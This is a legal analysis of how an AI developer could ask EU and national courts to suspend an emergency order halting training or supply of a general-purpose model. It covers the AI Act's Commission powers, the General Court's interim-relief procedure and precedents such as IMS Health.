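# Interim relief against emergency halts of AI development in EU and national courts

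## Who could order a halt in Europe, and which court could suspend it

Interim relief is a temporary order that a court makes before it decides whether a contested act is lawful. It matters most when a public authority has told a company to stop doing something, because the company must normally obey while the case runs. For a company that trains AI models (a developer), the most severe instruction would be a halt order, a public authority's binding order to stop training, running or supplying a model. No European court has yet ruled on a halt order. The rules that would apply come from earlier disputes over sugar, bananas, state aid and medicines.

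An order from an EU institution binds the company it names from the day the company receives it. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), challenging an EU act in court does not suspend it, although the court may suspend it if circumstances require. Judges also presume that an EU act is lawful until a court annuls it. National systems vary. In Germany, a legal challenge ordinarily suspends an administrative order, but the authority can declare the order immediately enforceable, and in an emergency it almost certainly would.

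The main action, in which the developer asks for annulment, comes too late to repair this, because EU judges usually need more than a year to reach judgment. A 90-day halt would expire long before then, and a finding that it was unlawful would not restore the lost time. Damages are possible in theory, but the EU pays them only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an ordinary legal error often falls short of that. A suspension, however, can give a developer working days back, because this form of interim relief stops the halt order from having effect until judgment or another set date.

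Which court can suspend a halt depends on who ordered it. The EU's General Court hears actions that companies bring against EU institutions. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court on points of law and answers questions of EU law from national courts (preliminary rulings). National courts hear challenges to the acts of national authorities, even when those authorities are applying EU law.

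### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission may supervise and enforce that chapter, which it does through its AI Office. A national authority concerned about a model can ask the Commission to use these powers.

The main power is in Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what the Commission may "request" of a provider (the Act's term for a developer that releases a model) where this is "necessary and appropriate":

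- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- mitigation of a risk, if a formal evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- steps to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Only a request for risk mitigation requires a prior evaluation. Read literally, this means the Commission could request a model's withdrawal, the most drastic measure on the list, without having evaluated it, though the general principle of proportionality would make that hard to defend. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision.

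Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the provider can then ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, the institution to which both Luxembourg courts belong, to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but it only gives the Commission the power to fine. A developer that ignored a request would therefore face a large fine some months later, with no clear daily penalty in the meantime.

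The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which announced the date, describes informal technical dialogues with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to the Commission's general answers on the Act, models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 will be covered only from 2 August 2027, so until then even Article 93 would not provide a legal basis for halting one of them.

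Parliament and Council amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They changed the control of AI systems, the finished products, such as chatbots, that companies build around a model, but left Articles 93 and 101 unchanged. Under the new wording in the European Commission's *Article 75* text, the AI Office has exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It must notify the national authority concerned before deciding to restrict, withdraw or recall such a system. The full amending text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority (the kind of body that polices product safety) over these systems, and lets it back its corrective orders with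 periodic penalty payments. A binding ban on a developer's chatbot therefore has a firmer legal basis than a binding ban on the model inside it.

The Commission has tried to close that gap through its own procedural rules. Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures "by decision" against the provider of a general-purpose model, before it opens any proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The measures may include keeping the model off the market. Article 5(3) is the nearest thing in EU law to a power to halt a model. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and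 Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

It is doubtful that the Commission could lawfully give itself that power. When the rules were still a draft, CCIA Europe argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation provide for interim measures against AI systems but not against models, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. The association represents computer and internet firms and has an interest in the answer, but its argument is serious. The Commission based the rules on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise it to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fine proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission would most likely reply that Article 93 already lets it seek a model's withdrawal, so Article 5(3)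 adds speed but no new kind of power, but this treats requesting a withdrawal as equivalent to ordering one.

CCIA Europe also complained that the clause gave providers no right to be heard. The Commission kept the clause in the final text but conceded some other points, such as giving providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. Article 101 of the Act sets no fine for disobeying an interim measure itself, so the Commission would have to punish the underlying infringement instead.

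### Why none of this clearly reaches training

All of these powers concern the supply of AI systems or models. The Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, according to the original 2024 text reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* entry. A developer that is still training a model has not yet supplied it.

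Article 2 takes most pre-release work out of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development of a system or model before its release or entry into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Commercial work can qualify too, because recital 25, in the copy that the Future of Life Institute publishes, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" research and development. The European Commission reads the Act the same way in its published questions and answers. The 2026 amendments did not change any of these exclusions.

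The line is not clear-cut, however. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release, and they must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that signatories to the code of practice for these models commit to proceed with development only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable. A determined Commission lawyer could argue that if a developer has infringed its risk duties during development, an interim measure should be able to apply to the development itself, since Article 5(3) names market access as just one example of what the Commission may order.

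The Act contains no express power to stop a training run, and using the developer's duties to do so would be a long stretch. Those duties apply to models that the Act covers, and a model that never reaches the market may never be covered. Pistillo concludes that development before a company starts to use a model internally arguably falls outside the Act. What happens after internal use begins is more contested. He argues that such use normally brings the Act into play, unless the sole purpose is scientific research, but he treats the question as open. If staff in Europe already work with an early version of a model, the Commission might therefore have a basis to act that the training run alone does not provide.

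### Other legal bases for an emergency halt

An EU government that wanted a halt quickly would probably look first at Article 122(1) TFEU. It allows the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission, by qualified majority and without the European Parliament. In 2022 the Council used it to make member states cut electricity demand at peak hours and to cap the revenues of some power producers, so the article can support real burdens on private companies. But those measures responded to an energy shortage. A halt because a model might be dangerous fits the wording poorly unless the danger is economic, such as a credible threat to payment systems or power grids. Parliament is also willing to contest the article's limits, and in 2025 it went to court over the Council's use of Article 122 for a defence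 loan scheme. The Council could therefore use the article to order a halt, but a developer would have many arguments against it.

Authorities might instead rely on national police law, which in many member states has a general clause allowing them to take the measures needed to avert a danger to public safety. The German states' police laws are the textbook example. Such clauses suit short interventions against a concrete danger. It is very uncertain whether one could justify stopping a large industrial project for three months based on test results that experts dispute, because national constitutional law often requires a specific statute for such a serious intrusion.

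According to Recital 1 of the AI Act, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it authorises them to. This counts against any national ban on supply. The argument is weaker for a ban on training, because Article 2(8) leaves training outside the Act, and it is hard to argue that the Act forbids states to regulate an activity it does not cover. The treaty freedoms to provide services and to set up a business would still apply.

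A government might justify the halt on national security grounds. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves their competences in that field. This is probably the strongest ground for a national halt where a model could, for example, help an attacker disable critical infrastructure. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

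Data protection authorities can already stop AI training in some circumstances. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them ban the processing of personal data, which includes training on it. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court in Dublin over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the AI model on the social network X, and X agreed to suspend that use. The power applies only to personal data, so a developer that removed such data could continue training, however worrying its model was.

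### The route to court

If the Commission addresses a decision to the developer, the developer can challenge it in the General Court under Article 263 TFEU, wherever the company has its seat. It must bring the action within two months. It can apply to have the decision suspended only if it has also brought such an action.

A rule of general application is harder to challenge. If an EU regulation banned all training runs above a certain size for 90 days without naming anyone, Article 263 would let a developer challenge it in the General Court in two situations. The first is where the regulation concerns the developer "directly and individually". The Court of Justice has read this phrase narrowly since *Plaumann* (1963), when it rejected a clementine importer's challenge because anyone could take up that trade. A developer would fail the test for the same reason even if it were the only company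 in Europe with a run of the forbidden size, since others could start one.

A company has a better chance in the other situation, where it challenges a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court of Justice limited that term to acts of general application that are not legislative. An amendment to the AI Act by Parliament and Council would be legislative, so it would not qualify. A Council regulation under Article 122 would not be legislative, because the treaty prescribes no legislative procedure for it. A company could therefore challenge such an emergency regulation directly in the General Court if the regulation itself imposed the halt, but probably not if it left national authorities to issue the orders.

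In that event the developer has to challenge the national order in a national court and argue there that the EU regulation behind it is invalid. The national court's powers are limited by *Foto-Frost* (1987). In that case the Commission had decided that a German company owed customs duty on binoculars imported from East Germany, and the finance court in Hamburg asked whether it could treat the decision as invalid. The Court of Justice answered that a national court may find an EU act valid, but only the EU courts may declare one invalid, because otherwise the same act might be valid in some member states but not others. A national judge who doubts an act's validity must refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court added that interim proceedings might call for an exception, and it later set out the conditions in *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta*. Those judgments govern what a national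 judge can do for a developer until the Court rules on validity.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act divide review between national and EU courts in the same way. A national judge who authorises an AI Office inspection may check that the coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union may review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

A company that could without any doubt have challenged an EU decision directly in the EU courts, but let the deadline pass, cannot dispute the decision's validity later in a national court. In *TWD* (1994), the Court of Justice applied this rule to TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf, a German yarn maker that had received state aid the Commission declared unlawful. The German government sent the company the decision and told it that it could sue, but it did not. Only when Germany later demanded the money back did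 the company argue, in a German court, that the Commission had been wrong. A developer that receives a Commission decision would therefore need to sue in Luxembourg within two months, even if a national authority enforces the decision. The bar does not apply where the developer's right to sue in Luxembourg is unclear, as with many general regulations, but a careful lawyer would still file both there and in the national court.

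### Can a developer challenge a "request"?

Article 93 is hard to fit into this scheme, because the Commission can send a developer a request that is not obviously an order. Under *IBM* (1981), an act is open to challenge only if it has binding legal effects that bring about a distinct change in the applicant's legal position. Judges decide this by looking at the act's substance, whatever it is called. If a request to withdraw a model does not meet that test, the main action is inadmissible and the application for suspension fails with it.

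The wording supports both sides. Article 93 uses the words "by decision" only for commitments, in paragraph 3, which suggests that the drafters meant something softer by "request". In the part on AI systems, the 2026 amendments also distinguish a "simple request" for information from a "decision", and the AI Office must point out the right to go to court only when it issues a decision. But nobody has to answer a simple request under those amendments, whereas a provider that fails to carry out an Article 93 request can be fined 3% of its turnover under Article 101. The European Commission's practice also supports treating an Article 93 request as a decision, because its procedural rules treat a request for access to a model under Article 92(3) as one.

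A request that named a model, set a deadline and mentioned Article 101 would probably count as a challengeable act, but a letter that opened a conversation about possible withdrawal would not. The Commission could argue that the developer can wait and contest the request when it contests the fine. The developer would then have to defy the request to reach a judge, risking a fine that could reach hundreds of millions of euros for a large company. That is hard to reconcile with the right to an effective remedy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

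Uncertainty about whether the request is a decision is dangerous mainly because a decision becomes final if it is not challenged within two months. A developer that treats the request as an invitation and disputes it only after being fined may learn that it was a decision and can no longer be challenged. The safe course is to sue at once, at the risk that the action is inadmissible. The Commission can also remove the doubt by using Article 5(3), which requires it to act by decision, but doing so would expose that clause's weak legal basis.

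### A 90-day order in three versions

The different routes can be compared using one hypothetical order. A developer with its seat and its data centre in an EU member state is partway through training a new general-purpose model. Tests on an early version suggest that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help, but the developer disputes the tests. On day 0, without first hearing the developer, an authority serves an order with immediate effect. For 90 days the developer must stop this one training run and may not supply any model that results from it. It may keep the weights (the numerical values that training has produced so far) and continue to sell its older models.

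The facts are the same in every version. Only the issuer and the legal power change.

| Version | Issuer and legal power | Court that could suspend the order |
|---|---|---|
| Commission order | The Commission, by a decision addressed to the developer. It relies on Article 5(3) of its procedural rules for supply, and on a broad reading of the same clause for training | The General Court |
| National order under an EU act | A national authority, which applies a Council regulation under Article 122 TFEU that tells member states to halt runs of this kind | A national court, within the limits that the Court of Justice has set |
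| Purely national order | A member state's government or police authority, under its own public safety or security law | A national court, under national rules on interim relief |

The middle version needs an invented regulation because no existing EU act would support such an order. Article 88 of the AI Act prevents national authorities from enforcing the Act's rules on models, and a GDPR order would cover only personal data. In the Commission version, the arguments for the ban on supply and the stop on training differ greatly in strength, so a judge could suspend one and leave the other in force.

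## How an application for suspension runs in Luxembourg

If the Commission issues the 90-day order itself, the developer has to obey it while asking the General Court for relief. The court may suspend the order under Article 278 TFEU and may also prescribe "any necessary interim measures" under Article 279.

Suspension under Article 278 is enough against a plain ban. Nobody needs a licence to train a model in the EU, so the developer may restart the run once the ban stops having effect. Suspension does not help against a refusal, however. If EU law one day required the Commission's approval for large training runs, and the Commission refused, suspending the refusal would still leave the developer without approval, so it would need a positive measure under Article 279. Chocrón Giráldez (2016), in *Interim Measures and EU Legislation*, gives the example of a German dispute over toys. Germany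 wanted to keep national limits on harmful substances that were stricter than the EU's, and the Commission had rejected part of its request. Suspending that decision would not have given Germany permission, so it asked for leave to keep its limits until judgment, which the EU courts granted in 2013.

Under Article 279, a developer that doubts it can get the whole order suspended could also ask, as a fallback, to continue training under conditions. It might offer to run the model only on isolated machines and to give the AI Office every test result, which would make it easier for a judge to treat the danger as contained. The boundary between Articles 278 and 279 is loose in practice, and applicants often invoke both.

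### Filing

Article 156 of the Rules of Procedure, as consolidated in August 2024 (General Court, 2024), ties the application to a main action, so the developer cannot get a quick suspension first and write its case later. It can lodge both on the same day, but they must be separate documents. *Practicalities & Pitfalls of Interim Measures by EU Courts*, a guide by two Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers (Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo, 2023), says applicants often put the request inside the main application and lose automatically.

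The application must set out the subject of the dispute, the circumstances that make the matter urgent and the arguments that establish a prima facie case. It must also contain all the available evidence supporting it. The practice rules of the General Court (2025) add that the judge must be able to understand the application without reading the main application, and that it should not normally exceed 25 pages. They also require a developer that wants relief before the Commission has answered to say so on the first page.

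The evidence must be "specific and precise", with detailed documents, certified where appropriate. Annexes can only support arguments already made in the 25 pages. A developer would want to file its accounts, its contracts for computing power and an expert's reply to the Commission's tests on the first day, because it has no right to a hearing or to a second round of written argument.

The developer also has to apply quickly. The rules set no deadline for the application itself, but Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo warn that a judge may take delay as a sign that the matter is not urgent. The halt also continues while the developer gathers documents. A developer that had been in talks with the AI Office for weeks could prepare most of the file in advance. The developer in the hypothetical case received no warning and would have to choose between applying in the first week with little evidence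 and submitting a better application later.

### One judge and three conditions

The President of the General Court decides alone on the application, by reasoned order. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo write that complex or high-profile cases may go to a larger formation. The Court of Justice did this in 2017, when 15 judges ruled on an application to stop logging in Poland's Białowieża Forest. But the General Court's articles on interim relief mention only the President, or a replacement if the President cannot act. One judge would therefore probably decide whether a halted training run could resume.

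The applicant must show a prima facie case and urgency, and where appropriate the judge also weighs the competing interests. These conditions are cumulative, so the judge may examine them in any order and dismiss the application as soon as one is not met. Judges usually start with urgency, and most applications fail there. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo mention one exception for acts that lack even the appearance of legality, which the judge must suspend at once without examining the other conditions.

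The President of the General Court (2025) used this freedom in *equensWorldline v ECB*. A German payments company had come second in a European Central Bank (ECB) tender for part of the digital euro, a contract worth up to EUR 58 million, and asked him to suspend the award. In his order of 22 October 2025, he assumed, without deciding, that the company had a strong enough case and that the matter was urgent. He then dismissed the application because the company's financial interest weighed less than the public interest in keeping the digital euro on schedule.

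The President never addressed the company's complaints about the tender. Likewise, a developer could have an excellent argument that the Commission had no power to adopt Article 5(3) of its procedural rules and still receive a refusal that does not discuss it.

### Suspension before the Commission has answered

In the ordinary procedure, the court serves the application on the Commission, and the President sets a short time limit for its reply, typically two weeks. In *equensWorldline*, the ECB replied after 15 days, and the President ruled without a hearing 83 days after the company applied. A developer that filed on the day it received the order and waited equally long would have seven days of the halt left. If the order expired before the ruling, the President would normally close the application without deciding it, because there would be nothing left to suspend.

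Article 157(2) of the General Court's Rules of Procedure is therefore the most useful rule against a short halt. It allows the President to grant an application before the other side has submitted its observations, and to vary or cancel that decision later even if nobody asks. Lawyers use this rule to obtain a provisional suspension, which lasts until the President rules on the application itself.

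Facebook obtained a provisional suspension in 2020, when the Commission demanded a large set of internal documents in a competition investigation. The President suspended the demand in late July, without waiting for the Commission's observations. He ruled on the application on 29 October and replaced the provisional suspension with a much narrower one. The provisional suspension had lasted about three months, as long as the entire halt in the hypothetical case.

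A developer should not expect the same treatment. Facebook could not have undone the disclosure once Commission officials had read the documents, and waiting did the Commission little harm beyond the delay. A developer would be asking a judge who had read only its side to let a training run continue, even though the Commission believes the run may produce a dangerous model. Most judges would refuse, or would grant only something narrow, such as a stay of an instruction to delete the weights. The hypothetical order lets the developer keep its weights, so the developer would lack its best argument for first-day relief.

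As a middle course, the President could give the Commission two or three days to reply on the provisional suspension alone and leave the rest for later, since Article 157 sets no minimum time for a reply. He can also ask the Commission to voluntarily hold off applying its decision until he rules, which can be faster than an order, according to Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo. The Commission is very unlikely to agree to let training resume days after declaring an emergency, but it might agree not to publish the decision, or to let engineers shut the run down in an orderly way.

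It is unclear whether *equensWorldline* is a second example of provisional suspension. The October order refers to an earlier order of 21 August 2025 but does not describe its content, and the General Court has not published the earlier order. That order may have suspended the award provisionally, refused to do so or settled a point of procedure. It did not grant relief before the authority was heard, because the ECB had submitted its observations on 15 August.

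Whatever it did, by mid-October it was not preventing the ECB from signing the contract. In results published on 2 October and updated on 15 October, the ECB listed signed agreements with both the winning bidder and equensWorldline, the second-ranked supplier. The President dismissed the application a week after the update. The case is therefore better evidence that, without a provisional suspension, the authority can carry out its decision while the judge is still considering whether to stop it.

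### After the order

An order of the President takes effect when the court serves it, so a successful developer could restart training the same day. Unless the order sets another end date, the suspension lasts until final judgment, so it would cover all the remaining days of a 90-day halt. The order does not bind the judges who later decide the main action.

The President may require the applicant to lodge security before the suspension takes effect. Security makes sense in disputes about money. For example, the Commission often agrees not to collect a fine during the main action if the company provides a bank guarantee. Security is poorly suited to a halt, because a deposit would not make a model less dangerous. To guard against that danger, a judge would do better to attach technical conditions to the suspension.

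A suspension can also end early. Under Article 159 of the General Court's rules, either side may ask the President at any time to vary or cancel the order because circumstances have changed. If new tests in week five showed that the model was more capable than anyone had thought, the Commission could cite them in such a request, and the developer might lose its suspension partway through the run.

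Article 160 similarly allows a developer whose application has failed to apply again on the basis of new facts, but not simply to present the old ones better. If the judge found on day 40 that the loss of a major customer was only a possibility, and the customer cancelled on day 50, the developer could file a new application, but the halt would continue while it waited for another ruling.

If the Commission renewed the halt on day 90, the developer might not need a new main action, because Article 86 of the rules allows an applicant to extend a pending action to an act that replaces or amends the one challenged. Companies and individuals under EU sanctions often do this when the Council renews the measures against them, as the General Court notes in its commentary on its 2025 caseload. The developer would still have to ask for suspension of the new decision.

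Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months and ten days of receiving the order. The Vice-President of that court normally decides the appeal. It covers only points of law, so the developer could argue that the President applied the wrong test for urgency but could not ask for a fresh assessment of its accounts. An appeal does not suspend the order.

For a 90-day halt, these rules make the President's first decision close to final. A developer that lost on day 60 would probably not get an appeal ruling before the halt ended. The Commission would have the same difficulty if the developer won. In September 2023 the President suspended Amazon's duty to publish a register of the advertisements on its site, and the Commission appealed. The Vice-President overturned the suspension in March 2024, after Amazon had benefited from it for six months. With a dangerous model the Commission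 would not want to wait that long, so it would probably ask the Vice-President to suspend the President's order during the appeal.

### When a government applies

A member state can also challenge the halt, without having to show that the act concerns it directly and individually. It normally challenges a Commission decision in the General Court, as companies do. If the halt is a Council regulation adopted under Article 122 TFEU, the member state goes straight to the Court of Justice under that court's Statute. There the Vice-President decides on interim relief or refers the application to a larger formation, and no appeal is possible.

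Governments have to meet the same conditions as companies. When Spain applied to suspend a measure on international coach services, the President of the General Court (2025) dismissed the application for lack of urgency, partly because the harm was hypothetical. A government also has to show harm to the interests it is responsible for, such as employment or a whole sector of the economy, and one company's losses are rarely enough. In a state aid case that Chocrón Giráldez describes, France argued unsuccessfully that recovering more than EUR 220 million from a ferry company would force the company into liquidation and so harm the state.

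It would be just as hard to argue that a 90-day halt to one training run would harm a national economy. A government could help more by intervening in the developer's case, where it can support the request for suspension without proving any harm of its own.

### The expedited procedure

A developer can also ask the court to decide the main action faster. It must file this request in a separate document at the same time as the main action, and should normally keep the main application to 25 pages. The Commission then has one month to file its defence. If the court agrees to expedite the case, it gives the case priority, normally allows only one exchange of written pleadings and holds a hearing soon afterwards. The developer has to show that the case is particularly urgent, but does not have to prove irreparable harm. If it wins, the court annuls the order.

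The General Court rarely grants requests for the expedited procedure. From 2021 to 2025 parties made 103 requests and the court granted 11. In 2025 parties made 15 requests, according to the court's annual statistics. The court granted 3, two of them in sanctions cases, and refused 11. Another 2 lapsed, for example because the party withdrew. (The outcomes add up to 16 because some requests date from the year before.)

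In the regulation of digital markets and services, the field closest to AI, the court granted one request in 2023 and refused one in 2024. The 2023 request came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which was contesting its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance lost the case after eight months.

The court can also expedite a case on its own initiative, as it did six times from 2021 to 2025, five of them in 2022. One of those cases resembles a halt more closely than ByteDance's does. In March 2022 the Council banned the broadcasts of the Russian state-funded channel RT France, with almost immediate effect. The President refused to suspend the ban, but the court expedited the main action and upheld the ban in July, less than five months after the channel sued.

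Even at that speed, the judgment would arrive after a 90-day halt had expired. The expedited procedure would be useful mainly if the Commission renewed the halt or made it indefinite, or if the developer wanted an early ruling to deter a second one. The developer could request it alongside suspension with little extra work, though its main application would have to be shorter. But judges are more willing to expedite a case that turns on a few points of law than one full of disputed technical evidence. A developer that wanted speed would therefore be better off arguing mainly that the Commission lacked the power to order the halt, and giving less emphasis to its objections to the test results.

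### Whether relief is too hard to obtain

The President granted one of the 39 applications for interim measures that ended in 2025. Low figures like this have led to a long argument over whether the EU courts are too strict. The court justifies its approach by the presumption of legality, which makes suspension an exception. Caution also makes practical sense because a single judge working from 25 pages and a short reply can easily misjudge a complicated technical decision, and a wrongful suspension may harm people who are not parties to the case.

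Critics reply that the right to an effective remedy means little if the judgment comes after the damage has been done. Main actions that ended in 2025 took 16 months on average, by the General Court's adjusted figure. The complaint comes from inside the court as well as from company lawyers, who have an obvious interest in making it. Iko Nõmm, one of the court's judges, and Lefèvre find in *The availability of interim measures before the General Court* (2023) that the EU courts have recently interpreted the conditions more flexibly. They still consider two remaining structural limits questionable: the requirement that the harm be irreparable, and the lack of any relief before the applicant has filed its main action.

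In public procurement cases, a losing bidder must prove serious harm but need not prove that it is irreparable, provided the bidder has a particularly serious prima facie case and applies before the contract is signed. Judges made this exception because bidders could otherwise almost never obtain relief in time. A developer under a short halt could argue that it faces the same problem, but no court has extended the exception to that situation.

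Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo observe that many applications fail because of procedural mistakes or poor evidence, and that judges never reach the substance of most of them. A well-advised developer with audited figures should therefore have better odds than the low overall success rate. Chocrón Giráldez adds that a refusal does not in itself violate the right to an effective remedy, since the law may make interim relief subject to conditions. That is correct, but the present conditions may still be the wrong ones.

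Of the two limits that Nõmm and Lefèvre criticise, the need to file a main action first would be harder to remove than the need to prove serious and irreparable harm. Article 278 refers to a "contested act" and Article 279 to "cases before" the court, so relief before any main action would probably require a treaty change. The words "serious and irreparable" appear in neither article, nor in Article 156 of the Rules of Procedure, which mentions only urgency. Judges developed the harm requirement and could relax it in the next case. It is also the greater obstacle for a developer, because the halt stays in force if the developer fails to prove such harm, whereas filing a main action first takes some days of drafting.

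## The first test: an arguable case that the halt is unlawful

Before a judge can suspend the halt, the developer has to show a prima facie case, which means that at least one argument (a "plea") that the order is unlawful must look serious on a first examination. Under the Court of Justice's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), one plea is enough if it appears, at first sight, "not unfounded". The General Court often uses the equivalent phrase "not without reasonable substance". A plea typically meets this test when it raises a complex legal question with no immediately obvious answer, so that only the judges in the main action can examine it properly.

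The judge therefore does not predict who will win, and a plea can pass this test even if it later fails. Amazon argued, among other things, that the advertising register infringed its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the EU Charter. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice accepted that lawmakers might have broad discretion in this field, but found that whether they had exceeded it was a major legal disagreement without clear precedents. Amazon therefore passed the first test, although it lost when he weighed the interests. Nearly 20 months later, the General Court (2025) rejected the Article 16 argument and dismissed the main action.

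Some applicants fail this test. In November 2025 the President of the General Court refused to stop the European Chemicals Agency from releasing documents that concerned two seed companies. The headnote, reproduced on the Slovenian website ZDSS (2025), gives the reason as "No prima facie case". Applicants who pass can still fail on another condition. In 2004 Microsoft met the first condition in its challenge to the Commission's abuse of dominance decision, but its request for interim relief failed for lack of urgency, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

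### IMS Health: a suspended emergency measure

The most useful precedent for a developer is *IMS Health*, in which a judge suspended an emergency measure that the Commission had ordered. IMS Health, an American company, sold drug makers reports on regional pharmacy sales in Germany, which it divided into 1,860 areas, or "bricks". Former senior staff founded two rival firms. In 2000 a Frankfurt court found that IMS held copyright in the brick structure and barred one of the rivals from using versions of it. That rival's new owner, NDC, asked for a licence. When IMS refused, NDC complained to the Commission that IMS was abusing a dominant market position.

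On 3 July 2001, while still investigating, the Commission ordered IMS to license the structure to its rivals without delay, with a penalty of EUR 1,000 for each day it did not comply. The Commission believed NDC's German business would otherwise close. The competition regulation of the time did not expressly provide for interim measures, but in *Camera Care* (1980) the Court of Justice had derived the power to order them from the Commission's power to end infringements. To use it, the Commission had to show a reasonably strong prima facie case of infringement, a likelihood of serious and irreparable harm, and an urgent need to act.

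IMS sued and applied for suspension on 6 August. Four days later, in *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the President of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) provisionally suspended the decision without waiting for the Commission's observations. He thought the Commission had arguably misread the case law. It also seemed to have exceeded its interim powers, because its decision legalised conduct that the German courts had found unlawful instead of preserving the existing situation. Finally, the Commission had gathered much of its evidence that the structure was an industry standard only after IMS had answered the charges, so IMS might not have had a fair chance to rebut it.

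On 26 October, 81 days after the application, the President extended the suspension until judgment. The main dispute was about *Magill* (1995), in which the Court of Justice held that refusing a copyright licence is an abuse only in exceptional circumstances. In that case, broadcasters' refusal to license their programme listings had blocked a new product, a comprehensive weekly guide. The refusal had no justification and kept rivals out of a secondary market. The Commission treated these circumstances as alternatives, but IMS argued that all were required, and its rivals wanted to sell much the same service on the same market. The President accepted that the Commission might be right, but still found a prima facie case because there was a serious dispute about the legal theory on which the whole decision rested.

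The Commission had argued for a higher threshold. In a main action, EU judges review complex economic assessments only for manifest errors, so the Commission said IMS had to show such errors at the interim stage too. The President disagreed. NDC appealed, and the President of the Court of Justice upheld the suspension in *NDC Health GmbH & Co. KG and NDC Health Corporation v Commission* (2002). He held that applying the limited review unchanged at the interim stage might reduce interim protection too much, and that the Commission's provisional assessments deserve no more weight than its final ones. The Court of Justice has also refused to apply a particularly strict version of the first test to orders to repay state aid.

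No court decided whether the Commission's order was lawful. The Commission withdrew it because competition on the market had changed, and the Court of First Instance closed the case in *IMS Health, Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). In 2004, however, the Court of Justice had treated the *Magill* conditions as cumulative when answering the Frankfurt court's questions in the copyright dispute, much as IMS had argued.

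The Commission rarely used such measures afterwards. The law firm Houthoff's commentary *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that the suspension contributed to a gap of nearly two decades before the Commission's 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. Meta said it would go to the General Court, according to the law firm Steptoe.

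Much of *IMS Health* would help a developer. An order under Article 5(3) of the Commission's procedural rules would also rest on a provisional finding of infringement, and the Commission could not demand an especially strong case from the developer merely because the halt was an emergency measure. If the halt depended on a novel reading of the AI Act, such as the view that its risk duties extend to training, the developer would need to show only a serious dispute about that reading, not prove it wrong. The President also wrote in October 2001 that interim measures are so exceptional that the conduct they target should normally fall clearly within the rules, and training before release does not fall clearly within the AI Act.

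The facts are less favourable to the developer. The Commission was protecting two competitors of IMS, whereas a halt would protect the public, which would count heavily when the judge weighed the interests. The licence also changed the market, but the Commission could present a halt as preserving the existing situation, because the developer keeps its weights and can resume later. The developer would answer that the halt changes the existing situation by interrupting a training run already in progress.

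### Lack of power to stop training

The developer's best plea is that the Commission had no power to stop the run. The developer would rely on CCIA Europe's objection that Article 5(3) goes beyond the Act, and on Article 2(8)'s exclusion of pre-release work.

The deadline for challenging the procedural rules directly has passed, but under Article 277 TFEU a company that challenges a decision may still plead that the general rule behind it is unlawful. If the plea succeeds, the court disregards the rule and annuls the decision. The Commission objected when Amazon made this plea, because the decision in that case did not rest directly on the provision about registers. A developer would not face that objection if the halt order cited Article 5(3) as its legal basis.

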